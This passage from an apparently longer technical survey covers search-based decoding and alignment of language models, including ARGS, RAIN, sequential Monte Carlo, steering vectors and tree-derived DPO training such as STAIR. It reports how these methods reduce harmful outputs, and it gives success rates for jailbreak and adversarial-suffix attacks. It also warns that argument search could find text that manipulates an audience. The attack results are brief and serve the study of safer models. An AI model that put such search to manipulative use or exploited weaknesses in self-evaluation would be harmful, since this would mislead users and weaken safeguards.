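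Google's announcement of Deep Think does not specify how many chains it uses, how they exchange information, how it chooses an answer or how much computation it needs. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* likens the system to self-consistency and tree of thoughts, and Johnivan (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date*, calls it "multi-agent", but neither description appears in the announcement. It is unclear whether Deep Think scores and prunes partial solutions as tree of thoughts does.

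*Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes the next version in similarly general terms, attributing its results to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the Pro version as GPT-5 Thinking run with parallel test-time compute. Both companies have since released newer models, which may work differently.

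### Counting the cost

Without knowing how much computation a system uses, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better method or a larger budget. The August 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues proposes that researchers report four quantities: the cost of generating text, the cost of evaluating it, the cost of checking results with other tools, and the total time taken. To make the costs comparable across different hardware, it approximates the computation for one problem as

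C ≈ 2·P₁·T₁ + 2·P₂·T₂ + C_verify

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the evaluator, T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens each one processes, and C_verify is the cost of other checks. The factor of 2 reflects roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter evaluator reads them once. Generating the text takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and evaluating it takes ten times as many. A paper that counted only the generated tokens would leave out most of the computation.

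A fair token count also has to include the text the models read. In the Game of 24, tree of thoughts generated far fewer tokens than the 100 chains, but its long prompts offset the difference. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at different budgets or the number of tokens per solved problem, alongside the usual scores. Their formula covers only answering, so papers on tree-based training would have to report the compute used for training separately.

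### Where explicit search still helps

External search is most useful when a program can reliably check the result, for example by running unit tests on code or verifying a numerical answer. Wei and colleagues report that MCTS-based methods often gain 10 to 40% over greedy decoding in such domains. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it produces only one answer. A reasoning model given the same total computation, with a few independent samples where possible, would be a stronger one.

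For open-ended writing without a clear test of correctness, the survey finds that search usually adds little to good ordinary decoding. It also advises against search when problems are short or easy, when the evaluator's scores track correctness poorly, and when checking takes up most of the budget. In these cases, reranking a few answers or taking a vote among them is often better. Search can also lower accuracy. Parascandolo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74.0% on GSM8K with tree of thoughts, compared with 86.2% when it simply answered.

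Parallel branches can also save time, because they can run simultaneously on different processors, while a single chain must produce its tokens one after another. When hardware is plentiful and time is limited, several moderately long chains may therefore do better than one very long chain, if the system has a good way to choose or combine their answers.

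## How can search steer a model without retraining it?

Developers usually align a language model by changing its parameters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Changing the objective requires another training run. Decoding-time alignment steers the model while it answers, without changing its parameters. Researchers have guided the search with a reward, restricted it with rules or templates, and changed how readily a reasoning model backtracks within its chain of thought.

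### The target distribution

Reward-guided methods mostly try to approximate the same target:

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and r(x, y) is the reward. The unmodified model writes y with probability p(y|x), and an ideally steered model would write it with probability π(y|x). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible responses gives probabilities that add up to 1. β is a positive number, and the smaller it is, the more the reward counts.

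Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour, and the model has only two possible responses. It writes a plan for harassment with probability 0.8 and advice on making a complaint with probability 0.2. The reward model scores the plan 0 and the advice 2.

| β | Weight of the harassment plan | Weight of the advice | Probability of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.24 | 23% |
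| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e^2 ≈ 1.48 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e^4 ≈ 10.92 | 93% |

The formula is the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the steered probabilities have moved from the original ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that the aim is to raise the reward while keeping the text fluent.

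The calculation is easy with two responses, but a real model can produce too many. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* that the total includes every possible sequence, so direct sampling takes too much computation to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

Rejection sampling avoids computing the total. The program draws a response from the unmodified model and accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), scaled so that it always accepts a response with the highest possible reward. In the example with β = 0.5, it always accepts the advice and accepts the harassment plan about 1.8% of the time, so it needs 4.7 draws on average to accept one response. It needs far more draws if good responses are much rarer than 20%.

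Search can save computation by evaluating partial responses and dropping bad ones early. Doing this exactly would require knowing the rewards each partial response will lead to, but those rewards can only be estimated.

### Guiding by reward

The simplest estimate is to give the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this at every token. Their program takes the k tokens that the language model considers most likely and gives each token v the score

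s(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text so far, v)

where LM(v) is the language model's own score for the token and w sets the weight of the reward. With w = 1.5, a token with a model score of 0.7 and a reward of 0.1 gets 0.85, and a less likely token with 0.2 and 0.5 gets 0.95. The greedy version would pick the second token.

Khanov and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. Some increase was expected, because the same reward model had guided the search. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the steered response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising w helped only up to a point, after which even the average reward fell. The researchers suspect that a large w favours tokens with an immediate reward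 at the expense of the response as a whole.

Other groups' safety tests of ARGS have produced conflicting results. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful responses 66% of the time without steering and 26% with ARGS. Li, Wang and colleagues found that ARGS lowered the success rate of harmful requests only from 100% to 96% on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Both groups were comparing ARGS with their own methods, and they used different models and judges.

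The reward model learned from complete responses, which is likely a weakness when it scores partial ones. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that scores for the first third of a response had little correlation with scores for the finished response, even if the text stopped at a natural break. Li, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation on HH-RLHF when they cut the text where the model was uncertain about the next token, which often marks the start of a new idea. Their method generates one such segment at a time and accepts or rejects it based on its reward. *TreeBoN* points out that their experiments did not cover responses longer than 128 tokens, so where the text stops may matter less as responses get longer.

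Another solution is to train an evaluator for unfinished text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a prefix scorer to estimate the average reward of the responses that the unmodified model would write from a given point. In one version, they sample responses and train the scorer to predict each response's final reward from every prefix. In the other, the training target is the scorer's own average prediction one token later, so the final reward gradually affects predictions for earlier prefixes. Both versions require training the scorer but leave the language model unchanged.

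The program can then multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ plays the role of 1/β. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for an objective defined token by token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than one for whole responses. Suppose token A leads to rewards of 0 and 2 equally often, while token B always leads to a reward of 1. Both have V = 1, so the program leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, the target distribution multiplies A's probability by (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 and B's by e ≈ 2.72, so A becomes more likely relative to B.

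The scorer can also choose among blocks of text. The program samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest V, and repeats. This method reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. The system can also show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-N must finish every response first.

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) looks ahead from each candidate token, as the earlier decoder for required words did, to avoid scoring very short fragments. In tests with keywords and length limits, it looked ahead 32 tokens. The score can come from a program or a reward model. When asked to summarise a passage in at most ten words, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model stayed within the limit 16% of the time with the instruction alone and 73% of the time when search was added.

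Harmlessness and helpfulness are harder to specify, and the results depended heavily on which reward the researchers chose:

| Steering | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Harmless on HH-RLHF | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Harmlessness reward | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Helpfulness reward | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| Both rewards combined | 100% | 67% | 67% |

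Rewarding only helpfulness more than halved the share of harmless answers on HarmfulQ, a set of harmful questions, while rewarding only harmlessness made the model less helpful than it was without steering. The combined reward did better than the safety instruction on all three measures, but a search with ten candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens writes up to 320 extra tokens for each token it keeps.

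### RAIN: a model that judges its own drafts

All the methods above need a reward from outside the language model. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), short for rewindable auto-regressive inference, uses the model's own judgment instead. Its nodes are short runs of tokens, called token sets. An inner loop explores possible continuations, and an outer loop decides which one to keep.

Each round of the inner loop works as follows:

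1. The program starts at the end of the text it has already committed to. It moves down the tree, choosing one candidate at each level, until it reaches a leaf.
2. The model judges whether the response so far is harmful.
3. The program updates the average score of every token set on the path.
4. The model proposes several continuations of the leaf, and the program adds them to the tree.
5. The program rewinds to the committed text but keeps the tree and its scores for the next round.

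In step 1, the program chooses the candidate with the largest value of

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where v is the candidate's average score, p is the probability the model gave it, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all the candidates at that point, and c is a constant that the researchers set to 2. The second term is an exploration bonus, as in UCT, but it also depends on p, so the search tries likely text first.

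Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank. The model assigns probability 0.6 to starting its answer with "To rob" and 0.3 to "Robbing is". The program tries "To rob" first because it is likelier. The model rates the continuation "To rob a bank" as harmful, which scores −1. The total for "To rob" is then −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.4, and that for "Robbing is" is 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.6, so the program tries "Robbing is" next. If this leads to "Robbing is illegal", which scores +1, the totals become about −0.15 and 1.42, and the search continues along that branch.

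The self-evaluation in step 2 is a multiple-choice question with the options "harmless" and "harmful", worth +1 and −1. Models sometimes pick an option because of its label, so the program runs the question twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and averages the scores. A model that always picks A gets +1 once and −1 once, so its bias averages out to 0.

Two further features save effort. After each evaluation, the program also adjusts the scores of sibling candidates with similar meanings, using a small separate model to measure similarity. If all the candidates at a node score badly and resemble each other, the program has the language model propose another.

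The inner loop stops when the most-visited candidate's value passes a threshold or when the program runs out of rounds. The outer loop then permanently adds that candidate to the response and starts a new search from there. RAIN can therefore rewind only the text it is still exploring.

Li, Wei and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from the HH dataset, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmless. The last column gives the accuracy of the models' self-evaluations, as judged by GPT-4.

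| Model | One response, harmless | Best of 500, chosen by the model, harmless | RAIN, harmless | Self-evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

On LLaMA 30B, RAIN cut harmful responses by more than four-fifths without making the model less helpful, but took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation. Ten human judges found a similar improvement with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where the share of harmless responses rose from 89.5% to 96.6%.

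One objection to RAIN is that a model with poor judgment is a poor judge of itself. The 7-billion-parameter models' self-evaluations were barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. Li, Wei and colleagues reply that even a small advantage over chance is usable, and RAIN did gain about five points on those models. But averaging only removes errors that vary from one evaluation to the next. If a model consistently considers some kind of harmful advice harmless, every evaluation repeats the mistake and the search steers towards that advice. Swapping the labels doesn't help, because it corrects only a preference for A or B.

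Li, Wang and colleagues' tests also suggest that RAIN does little for small models. It lowered the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench from 100% to 95% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 71% to 68% for Mistral 7B. On a second safety benchmark, Mistral's rate rose from 85% to 89%. RAIN works best on models that already recognise harm but don't reliably avoid it. Self-evaluation accuracy reached 98% with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so newer models may well suit RAIN better than most of those originally tested.

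RAIN also blocked many attacks that append a string of odd characters to a harmful request. It cut the success rate against Vicuna 33B from 94% to 19% for strings optimised separately for each model and prompt. But the attackers had optimised these strings against ordinary generation, and the researchers make no claim about attacks designed to fool RAIN's self-evaluation as well.

### Guiding by structure

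When a user can state a requirement exactly, a program can enforce it during the search. One way is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses, called particles, at the same time. It repeatedly extends each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by a score for that extension, and resamples the particles so that those with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

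Suppose the fourth word of a sentence must be "Glasgow". Four particles have three words each, and the program adds "Glasgow" to all of them. Each particle's new weight is the probability the model gave to that word:

| Particle | Weight | Share of the total | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year begins Glasgow | 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.002 |
| She works in Glasgow | 0.004 | 20% | 0.8 |
| We drove to Glasgow | 0.006 | 30% | 1.2 |
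| He moved to Glasgow | 0.010 | 50% | 2.0 |

The program draws four new particles according to these shares. A typical draw would contain one copy of the second sentence, one of the third and two of the last. The program then resets the weights to be equal, and each copy continues separately. All four original particles satisfied the rule, but resampling removed the one that made no sense.

This method keeps particles at random in proportion to their weights, whereas beam search would always keep the highest-scoring ones. Under mild conditions, this random selection makes the method's results approach a known target distribution as the number of particles grows. If a response's weights multiply to exp(r/β), that distribution is the reward-weighted one from the start of this section. A continuation with a weight of zero is never kept.

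Normally a person has to write the steps and weights for each task. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to a language model. In the paper's system, DisCIPL, a capable Planner model reads the task and writes a short Python program. The program sets how much text copies of a smaller Follower model write at each step, how that text is scored, and how the finished text is checked. For a gift list with a budget, the program can subtract each price, show the Follower how much money is left, and drop any partial list that goes over. If the program crashes, the Planner gets the error message and tries again.

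The main experiments used GPT-4o as the Planner and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the Follower, with 32 particles. COLLIE is a benchmark of writing tasks with exact rules, such as the number of characters or the position of a word. The puzzles include poems, budgets and travel itineraries. The table gives the share of valid responses, with GPT-4o-mini's coherence rating out of 10 in brackets.

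| Method | COLLIE sentences | COLLIE paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 alone | 4% (9.0) | 60% (7.8) | 8% (8.7) |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% (9.1) | 87% (9.3) | 25% (9.4) |
| DisCIPL with sequential Monte Carlo | 81% (5.7) | 88% (7.5) | 42% (6.4) |
| o1 | 95% (7.7) | 99% (8.8) | 82% (9.0) |

On sentences and puzzles, the small model followed the rules better than the model that had written its program, but its text was less coherent. The reasoning model o1 did better on both measures. The approach is therefore more useful for enforcing rules on an inexpensive model than for producing the best writing.

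More search also made one task worse. The Planner tended to resample after every word, and words that were likely in ordinary text got higher weights. With more than eight particles, the search often discarded the required words because they were unlikely. Grand and colleagues note that longer steps would solve this, but the Planner kept using single-word steps even when they showed it an expert's program.

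*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) varies the branches of a tree of thoughts by having a controller model pick actions from a fixed menu. Tree search usually varies branches by raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, but the resulting branches are often alike. To argue for banning single-use plastics, the controller might pick the topic "success of existing bans" and the structure "exemplification". The program then gives the generator a note about the topic and starts its next step with "For example". An evaluator scores the steps, and the program keeps the best, as in beam search.

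On a creative writing test at the highest temperature, eight responses from STATe contained an average of 4.94 distinct ideas, compared with 2.78 for tree of thoughts. STATe's quality score was also higher, at 3.73 compared with 2.40.

The chosen actions control much of the text. In 1,000 arguments on one topic, GPT-5-mini detected the requested structure in 99.7% of the steps and the requested subtopic in 87.8%. The structure rate is high partly because the program itself writes the opening words. In the finished arguments, the rates were 96.2% for structure and 93.5% for subtopic.

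A statistical model given the order and position of the actions predicted the judges' rankings of argument quality better than one given only which actions had occurred. The researchers used the first model to pick promising sequences that the search had not tried. The resulting arguments beat those from randomly chosen sequences in 78.7% of comparisons between arguments of similar length.

Bamberger and colleagues describe their findings as associations, because each action depends on the earlier ones. The last test is closer to an experiment, because the researchers chose the sequences themselves. It suggests that whole sequences affect the judge's ranking, but it doesn't identify which action is responsible. The judge was a language model, but in a study with 288 people it agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time on the same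 question. The researchers also warn that the same search could find the arguments most likely to manipulate a particular audience.

STATe's actions encourage certain steps, whereas *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) restricts which steps the search can take. A language model turns the user's strategy into pairs of an intent and a constraint. In the board game Risk, an intent might be "Reinforce a border to deter enemy", with the constraint "Place 5 troops on Territory A". MCTS then adds a move to the tree only if it satisfies the current constraint.

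The researchers compared the resulting troop placements with human placements for the same strategies, using a distance measure where lower is better. With GPT-4.1, ordinary MCTS scored 0.76 and the constrained version 0.51. Chain of thought scored 0.54 without any search, so the constraints mostly offset how much unguided search had worsened the placements. On 100 examples, applying the constraints during the search gave a distance of 0.75 in 9.8 seconds, while filtering the moves afterwards gave 0.86 in 13.6 seconds.

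If the model misreads the user's strategy, its constraints can exclude the right move before the search considers it. In Risk, a rule-based program checks the constraints, but the checks are less strict elsewhere. For arithmetic, the system relies on a language model to check them, so the search again depends on a fallible judge.

### Adjusting a model's own backtracking

Reasoning models already explore alternatives within a single chain of thought, and researchers may be able to adjust this behavior directly. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Their method changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

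They first had the models work through 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label the passages in which a model dropped its current approach for another. For each layer, they then computed

u = average activation in backtracking passages − average activation overall

The averages include the token just before each passage, where the model may already be switching approaches. If the averages were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3), the steering vector u would be (0.5, −0.1), though real activations have thousands of numbers. The researchers estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the next token, and picked a layer with a large effect. That was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

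Adding the vector while the model wrote increased backtracking on 50 new tasks, and subtracting the vector reduced it. Similar vectors had the same effect on expressing uncertainty and testing examples. The effects appeared in all three models tested.

The experiments measured how often the models backtracked, not whether their answers improved. GPT-4o labelled the backtracking, sometimes missing it and sometimes marking it where there was none. A model could also write "Wait" more often without exploring anything useful. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether the method works on models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The vector is limited as a means of alignment because it has no evaluator. It can make a model abandon its approach more often, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful approach from a harmless one.

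### Access, cost and control

The methods differ in what they require from the model, how much computation they add, and what a user can ask for:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost while answering | What the user can specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Token scores and a reward model | k reward evaluations per token | Anything the reward model can score |
| Controlled decoding | Token probabilities or sampled blocks, and a trained prefix scorer | Scoring every token, or writing K blocks to keep one | One or more trained rewards |
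| DeAL | Token probabilities and a scorer | A lookahead for every candidate | Rules in code or rewards |
| RAIN | Samples with their probabilities | About four times the time on large models | A principle in plain language |
| DisCIPL | The Follower's token probabilities | One program and many parallel drafts | A task with rules a program can check |
| STATe | Control over the opening words of each step | Several scored branches per step | Topics and structures from a menu |
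| Constraints-of-Thought | Proposed moves and a checker | A short tree search | A strategy in plain language |
| Steering vectors | Internal activations | Almost none after extraction | More or less of a behaviour |

Reward guidance suits goals that people can recognise but not define, and it fails where the reward is wrong. Its running time varies greatly with how often the program calls the reward model. In Li, Wang and colleagues' test, ARGS with 40 candidates made 5,120 reward-model calls for a response of 128 tokens and took 239 minutes to produce 100 responses. Their own segment-by-segment method made about 39 calls per response and took 76 minutes to produce 100 responses.

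Rules and templates give users more precise control, but only over properties that someone can write into a program or list in a menu. For example, a program can guarantee that a message contains no telephone numbers, but not that it is free of manipulation. Steering vectors require the least computation but give the least precise control.

The choice of method often depends on how much access someone has to the model. Only someone who can run the model's weights can add a steering vector. Bamberger and colleagues note that the interfaces for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini don't let users write the beginning of the model's response, which STATe requires. Outside developers can still sample complete responses and check them, but the finer-grained methods are mostly available to the model's developer or to users of open-weight models.

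Search steers a model from outside its parameters, so if the weights are open, anyone can run the model without the search. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the responses RAIN produces. Their main aim is to avoid the slower answers that search causes, but fine-tuning would also build the safer behaviour into the model itself.

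## How do search trees become training data for alignment?

Li, Wei and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the responses that RAIN's search selects, but this uses only the winning path through the tree. The tree also contains alternatives that the program tried and rejected. Researchers use these to make preference pairs, which are two continuations of the same text with one marked as better.

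### Why sibling branches make good pairs

Suppose a model writes two five-step solutions and only one reaches the right answer. That solution is better overall, but comparing the two doesn't show which step caused the other to fail. Four of the five steps in the failed solution may be sound, and training against the whole solution can make those steps less likely too.

Sibling branches share all their text up to the fork. If 75% of the completions from one sibling succeed and only 25% of those from the other do, the difference must come from the step where they diverge or from sampling error. As with Math-Shepherd's labels, sampling error can be large when there are few completions.

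*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes MCTS as a common way to estimate the values of steps for such pairs. But pairs that differ at one step can also be made without a tree. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, that keeps the correct opening steps of a solution and pairs its first wrong step with a correct one. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method that generates faulty versions of a solution from chosen steps onwards. Building a tree is therefore worthwhile only if it produces better pairs than methods that need less computation.

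### Direct preference optimisation

Most of the work in this section uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train on pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method. Unlike RLHF, DPO trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the method from the same target distribution that reward-guided decoding tries to approximate, π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

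r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / p(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. DPO never needs it. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

For a pair of sibling steps, the loss that training minimises is

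L = −log σ( β · log[π(z₊|x, s) / p(z₊|x, s)] − β · log[π(z₋|x, s) / p(z₋|x, s)] )

Here, s is the reasoning the siblings share, z₊ is the preferred next step, and z₋ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns probabilities π, and a frozen copy from before training assigns probabilities p. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula with whole responses and no shared reasoning.

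At the start of training π equals p, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred step and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, training therefore still pushes the two probabilities apart strongly, so a larger β tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

*GPO* (2025) proves that step-level DPO has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning objective that weights each step by exp(advantage/β). A step's advantage is how much better it does than the average continuation from the same state. The proof assumes that both steps in a pair come from the original model and that the preferred one has the higher advantage. With β = 0.5, a step with an advantage of 0.25 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with an advantage of −0.25 gets 0.61. TreeRL's reward includes a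 similar comparison, but DPO can also train on a stored set of pairs.

Over-optimisation can still occur with DPO, even though there is no separate reward model for the language model to exploit. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how the problem would appear. DPO also trains the language model directly on any pairs that the search mislabelled.

### Learning from what tree of thoughts rejected

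*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the branches that tree of thoughts kept and rejected. The program samples ten thoughts for each state, has the model judge each one "likely" or "impossible" to help, and keeps the best five at each level. After the search, it pairs each thought on a chosen path with every sibling that isn't on one, and marks the thought on the path as preferred. A thought can be marked as rejected even if the model scored it above its sibling, because the labels depend only on which paths were chosen at the end.

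The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen paths. The table gives average accuracy on seven datasets covering multi-step question answering, fact checking and arithmetic.

| Model | Tree of thoughts while answering | Fine-tuned on chosen paths | Fine-tuned on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.1% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 45.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 45.8% | 49.1% |

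After training on the pairs, the models answered with a single chain of thought and did about as well as the search that had produced their training data. The search took 57.5 times as long on average. On Mistral 7B, it took about 70 minutes per question, compared with 48 seconds for the trained model.

Training on the rejected branches as well as the chosen paths added two to three points over training on the chosen paths alone. Pairing whole paths instead of steps worked less well, which Zhang, Du and colleagues attribute to the long openings that paths from the same tree often share. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If two paths both begin "5 + 4 = 9" and differ only in a later sum, the probability of the shared opening appears on both sides of the DPO formula and cancels, so the model learns nothing about it. Step-level pairs also compare each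 step in the opening with its siblings.

The experiments on individual design choices used one small model and Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, so small differences in their results mean little. The experiments do suggest that training requires a minimum amount of data. Training on pairs from fewer than 80 questions made the model worse, and the gains levelled off at about 120 questions.

The method doesn't use known correct answers because the model judges its own thoughts. This makes the data easy to produce, but as with RAIN, nothing corrects the model's consistent mistakes.

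### Repeating the search as the model improves

A fixed set of pairs also goes out of date. As training changes the model, it starts to make mistakes that the original model rarely made, so the pairs don't cover them. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xie, Goyal and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that training on pairs from a fixed model can fail for this reason, and that taking pairs from the latest model avoids the failure. They therefore alternate between searching and training, as AlphaZero did for board games.

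The search scores a state by taking the model's confidence that the reasoning is correct, then adding 1 if the final answer is right or subtracting 1 if it is wrong. At each depth, the program pairs the highest-scoring sibling, as the preferred step, with the lowest-scoring one, as the rejected step. Visit counts determine how much training trusts each pair. If the search visited the preferred step nine times and the rejected one three times, training treats the label as 75% certain.

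The most useful comparison is with a version that sampled whole answers but used the same kinds of checks and a similar amount of computation. Every method in the table starts from the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B. ARC-C contains science exam questions and CSQA commonsense questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond initial fine-tuning | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
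| Pairs of whole answers, repeated | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Pairs from MCTS, starting model only | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| Pairs from MCTS, repeated | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

The tree made a large difference only on CSQA, where it led by almost 12 points. On GSM8K and ARC-C it led by about one point, and on MATH it was slightly behind. The CSQA result also needs a caveat, because Mistral fine-tuned to answer without any reasoning scored 79.3%.

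Label quality mattered at least as much in mathematics. When the search also had access to reference solutions, the share of correct training labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. Xie, Goyal and colleagues also found that, without an example answer in the prompt, the model's self-evaluation was no better than chance at separating right from wrong reasoning on MATH. Many mathematics problems have reference solutions, but safety questions often have no equivalent.

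### STAIR: searching for safe reasoning

Safety training commonly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests immediately. This works when the harm is obvious, but it gives the model little practice at examining requests whose purpose is unclear. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, in three stages, to reason about the risks before answering.

In the first stage, the models learn a response format that the search program can split into steps. GPT-4o wrote responses to about 20,000 prompts, half of them safety-related and half ordinary. Each response has titled reasoning steps, a marker at the end of each step, and a separate final answer. The researchers removed unsafe and wrongly formatted responses and fine-tuned the models on the rest.

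The second stage runs MCTS over the reasoning steps. It completes 200 search iterations for each prompt and generates four candidate steps whenever it expands a state. Each rollout ends in a final answer, which the model rates for safety and helpfulness. Each round of training uses about 10,000 prompts, so it produces at least two million complete answers.

In the third stage, the researchers train a process reward model on the same trees, for use when the finished model answers.

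### A reward that puts safety first

Let S be an answer's safety and H its helpfulness, both between −1 and 1, with S positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward R that meets three conditions:

- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, because detailed help with a harmful request does more damage than vague help.
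- At some fixed level of safety, R differs from H only by a constant, and at some fixed level of helpfulness, R differs from S only by a constant.

They assume that helpfulness changes the reward at a rate that depends only on safety, so R = F(S) · H + G(S). The simplest F with the right signs is F(S) = S. At S = 1, R then differs from H only by a constant, as required. For R to follow S when H is fixed at −1, −S + G(S) must equal S plus a constant. Setting the constant to zero gives G(S) = 2S, and therefore

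R = S · H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Since H is never below −1, H + 2 is always between 1 and 3. R therefore has the same sign as S, and an unsafe answer can never score higher than a safe one, however helpful it is. Fixing H at 0 in the last step would have given S(H + 1) instead, and a completely unhelpful answer would score 0 whether it was safe or not.

Here are three possible answers to a harmful request:

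| Answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 × 2.9 = −2.32 |
| Plain refusal | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 |

Ranking by helpfulness alone would have put the harmful answer first.

In practice, the model rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 but only classifies answers as safe or unsafe, so S is either 1 or −1. Safe answers score between 1 and 3, and unsafe ones between −3 and −1. A borderline answer gets the same S as a clearly safe one if the model classifies both as safe.

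The program then averages these rewards over the rollouts from each step. Suppose one step considers how someone could misuse the information. Three of its four rollouts end in a plain refusal worth 1.5 and the other ends in a harmful answer worth −2.5, so its value is 0.5. A sibling step starts planning the answer immediately. Only one of its four rollouts ends in a refusal and the other three end in harmful answers, so its value is −1.5. The program pairs the two steps if the higher value and the gap between the two values each exceed a set threshold.

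Averaging weakens the guarantee, however. A step that leads to a very helpful safe answer (3) 60% of the time and an unhelpful unsafe one (−1) 40% of the time averages 1.4, which is higher than the average of 1 for a step that always leads to a useless refusal. The rule that safety comes first therefore holds for finished answers but not necessarily for the steps the model trains on.

### What STAIR achieved

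After each search, the researchers train the model with step-level DPO and use the new model for the next search. They run this cycle three times. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The StrongReject column averages scores over two adversarial versions of a set of harmful requests, where 1 is the safest possible score. WildChat gives the share of highly toxic real user prompts that the model refused. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses over GPT-4's on general instructions.

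| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
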